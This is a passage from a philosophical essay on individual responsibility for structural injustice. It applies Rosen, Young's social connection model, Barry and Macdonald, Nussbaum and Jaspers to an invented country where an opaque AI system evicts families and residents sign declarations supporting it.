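Suppose a friend begins to tell the shop assistant about a cousin's eviction, and the assistant changes the subject. If she suspects that listening would mean she had to stop signing, changes the subject for that reason, and also thinks she ought to listen, she meets even Rosen's condition. If the subject merely bores her, Rosen would probably excuse her, which seems too generous. Someone who cares so little about other people that their troubles never seem worth asking about can be criticized for that. But his argument is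 a good reason to be patient with a 20-year-old who grew up under the system and has never heard anyone question it.

An opaque system gives people a limited excuse. If nobody can find out why it chose a particular family, nobody is to blame for not knowing, but the residents may still be able to see that a whole street is empty. If the system publishes false figures, people who believe them have a good excuse until they come across evidence that the figures are wrong. Opacity is also a reason not to vouch for the system. If the shop assistant's declaration says that the system treats everyone fairly, she may not know that this is false, but she knows that she cannot check it.

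Some people can do more than others to find out the effects of what they do. Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, argue that responsible people may have to improve their ability to do so. Clothing companies said for years that they could not know what went on in their subcontractors' factories. Campaigners replied that the companies should set up ways to monitor the factories.

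By the same reasoning, ministers who bought a system that nobody could inspect cannot use that as an excuse. The shareholder risks very little by asking a question at the annual meeting, but the shop assistant may put her next loan at risk by asking the same question, so she has a better excuse for not asking.

### Young's alternative

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought it was often a mistake to start by asking whom to blame, as arguments about excuses do. In her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes a single mother called Sandy whose landlord sells the building to a developer. Sandy meets some discrimination when she looks for another flat, but her main difficulty is that she can't afford anything within reach of her job, and she ends up homeless. Most of the landlords, developers and tenants whose choices led to this were acting within the usual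 rules.

Young calls harm of this sort structural injustice. It exists when institutions and many people's ordinary actions together expose some groups to domination or deprivation, while giving others power or plenty. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) argues that the usual way of assigning responsibility, which she calls the liability model, cannot deal with such injustice alone. Under that model, people are responsible for harm they caused knowingly and voluntarily, and can be punished or made to pay for it. This works for a factory owner who breaks labour law, but less well for someone who buys a shirt from a shop such as J. C. Penney, which at the time had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, because nobody can trace what that purchase did to any particular worker.

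Young therefore adds the social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process has a responsibility to help change it, whether or not they are to blame. Punishing the factory owner does not release the other people involved from this responsibility, and the rules they all regard as normal may be unjust. The responsibility concerns mainly what people do next. Because they share it, they can fulfil it only by acting together, for instance by persuading others, organising and putting pressure on those in power.

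Her approach is partly practical, because accused people tend to defend themselves or blame someone else, and neither helps a garment worker. The approach also builds on Arendt's distinction between guilt, which only individuals can bear for what they have done, and political responsibility, which a nation can bear for what earlier generations did.

The model implies that the shop assistant need not feel guilty about the evictions but cannot say that they are none of her business. It also implies that victims share responsibility. Young thinks that garment workers have the strongest interest in changing their factories and know the most about them, though workers who cannot form unions may need help from richer people abroad. The evicted families would likewise have a part in bringing about change, but this doesn't mean that they brought the evictions on themselves.

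Young's model fits the invented country better if ministries handed over their powers one at a time and nobody intended the result, because that case is much more like Sandy's. If a clique ordered the evictions, the clique is liable in the ordinary way, and the model only adds duties for everyone else.

### How much each person should do

Young thinks that some people owe more effort than others. According to a review of her book *Responsibility for Justice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, what we can ask of people depends on their power over the process, their privilege, their interests and their collective ability, which is their ability to organise with others. Privilege matters because well-off people can change their habits more easily. The table applies all four factors to the invented country.

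| | Power | Privilege | Interest | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Can lose or delay a few notices | Has a salary, but would lose it by leaving | His post depends on the evictions | Strong while the office needs most of its 100 officials |
| Engineer | Helps to keep the whole system running | Could probably find similar work elsewhere | Her salary comes from the system | Strong while the system needs its engineers |
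| Shareholder | Has a tiny share of the votes | Could sell and lose 8,000 a year | Profits from things as they are | Moderate, if other owners will vote with him |
| Tenant | Has almost none | Has a better flat, but did not choose it | Gained from an eviction, but could be evicted himself | Moderate, with others whom the system moved |
| Shop assistant | Has almost none alone | Has little to fall back on | May earn more than before, but has no secure home | Potentially strong, because millions sign |

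In the table, the engineer has the greatest responsibility, since she has more power than the others and few colleagues to persuade. The shareholder has little power, but he has the time and money to find other owners who object. This responsibility is separate from any compensation that he or the tenant may owe. The table can't settle every comparison, because Young gives no rule for weighing one consideration against another.

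The shop assistant can contribute more than her position suggests. Her employer can easily dismiss her if she alone refuses to sign, but he may have to close for a month if 150 of the shop's 200 staff refuse in the same week. She does not have to go first, but on Young's view she should help find out whether the others would refuse too.

Barry and Macdonald distinguish how much a responsibility demands from how hard it is to justify ignoring it. Some of the shop assistant's duties demand very little, but ignoring them is hard to justify. For example, she should not report a colleague who refuses to sign, or avoid him in the canteen afterwards.

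If collective action fails to change the system, residents could still soften its effects. If the country has four million households, one in 800 could take in an evicted family, which would house all 5,000 families that year. The system might forbid this, but residents could help until it did.

### Whether blame can be avoided

In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objects that a duty about the future becomes a past failure if it is neglected. Suppose the shop assistant ought to help organise her colleagues this year, and she could do so safely but does nothing. By next year she will have failed in that duty. If she does nothing for ten years, it seems odd to tell her every year that she has a responsibility but no reason to feel guilty. People could then put off their duties forever without deserving blame.

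Young was willing to criticise people who do too little, but she did not want to blame them. The distinction is thin, and Nussbaum seems right that somebody who persistently does nothing is to blame. But people can't fight every injustice, so a resident who spends her evenings caring for refugees may have done her share. And even somebody who does nothing for ten years is to blame only for failing to help, which is usually a lesser fault than causing the evictions.

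Another objection is that Young is too gentle with people who made a clear choice. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* applies her model to American citizens and the war in Iraq. The paper praises the model for directing citizens towards reform, but objects that it plays down their culpability for re-electing George W. Bush and so voting to continue the war. In the invented country, people who voted for irreversible AI rule after reading that it would evict families would be in a similar position, because they did more than follow accepted customs.

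Barry and Macdonald go further and doubt that Young needed a separate model. Like Lawson in the case of the three attackers, they hold that people who cause a harm together can all be liable for it, even if nobody's contribution was necessary. Finding one of them liable does not clear the others. Barry and Macdonald also think people can be liable for contributing indirectly to a harm if they could reasonably have foreseen it and avoided contributing without great sacrifice.

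They also doubt that blame discourages people from acting. Campaigns that blamed Nike for conditions in its suppliers' factories seem to have made ordinary shoppers more willing to act. This is fair evidence against Young's practical argument, though shoppers may respond better to blame aimed at a large company than to blame aimed at themselves.

If Barry and Macdonald are right, many people who take part in structural injustice are complicit. Lawson's principle about knowing contributions implies the same. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) describes her theory as a response to shoppers who felt responsible for distant workers although they did nothing morally wrong by buying clothes. Her critics would say that some of those shoppers acted wrongly, because they knew about the factories and could easily have bought something else.

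The shareholder fits that description because he can foresee the evictions and sell his shares, but the shop assistant mostly does not, because refusing would require a great sacrifice from her. Barry and Macdonald's account thus excuses her for a reason unrelated to structures. Young's model is still useful for people like her, who are not to blame but could do something.

### Jaspers on guilt

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers dealt with a similar problem in *The Question of German Guilt* (1946). The Nazis had forced him out of his professorship in 1937, and his wife was Jewish. After the war many people accused the Germans as a whole, and Jaspers thought they were confusing four kinds of guilt. In *Comments on Iris M. Young*, Gordon reads one of Young's articles as an application of Jaspers's book to the United States and other rich countries.

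| Kind of guilt | What a person is guilty of | Who can judge | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Breaking the law | A court | A minister who hid illegal evictions during the handover |
| Political | Being a citizen of a state that did wrong | The victor, who should respect law | Adults who belonged to the state that handed over its powers |
| Moral | One's own wrong acts, even under orders | One's conscience, and close friends | The official who signs notices |
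| Metaphysical | Failing in solidarity with other human beings | God alone | A neighbour who watches an eviction and stays indoors |

Political guilt, like Young's responsibility, does not depend on a citizen's personal conduct, so even someone who opposed the government may have to help pay reparations. But political guilt concerns what the state has already done, whereas Young asks people to change what is still happening. The idea also assumes that citizens have some part in how they are governed. In the invented country, that is plausible for adults who lived through the handover, but much less so for people born afterwards.

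Jaspers judges outward conformity more harshly than Young does. He thought that Germans who lived in disguise, falsely declaring loyalty and giving Hitler salutes, incurred moral guilt even though they could hardly have survived otherwise. The shop assistant might reply that she cannot be guilty of something she was justified in doing. She has a good case, since her signature does others very little harm. But Jaspers meant moral guilt as something for people to examine in themselves, and she might well ask whether she needed to sign so readily.

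Metaphysical guilt is harder to accept. Jaspers wrote that Germans who had not gone into the streets when the regime took their Jewish friends away were guilty of being alive, although their deaths would have saved nobody. His former student Arendt used the word "guilt" more strictly. She thought that feeling guilty without having done anything specific was as wrong as feeling innocent when one is guilty, and warned that if everyone is guilty, nobody is. On her view, the neighbour who stays indoors during an eviction he could not have stopped may feel grief or shame, but should not confess to a crime that other people committed.
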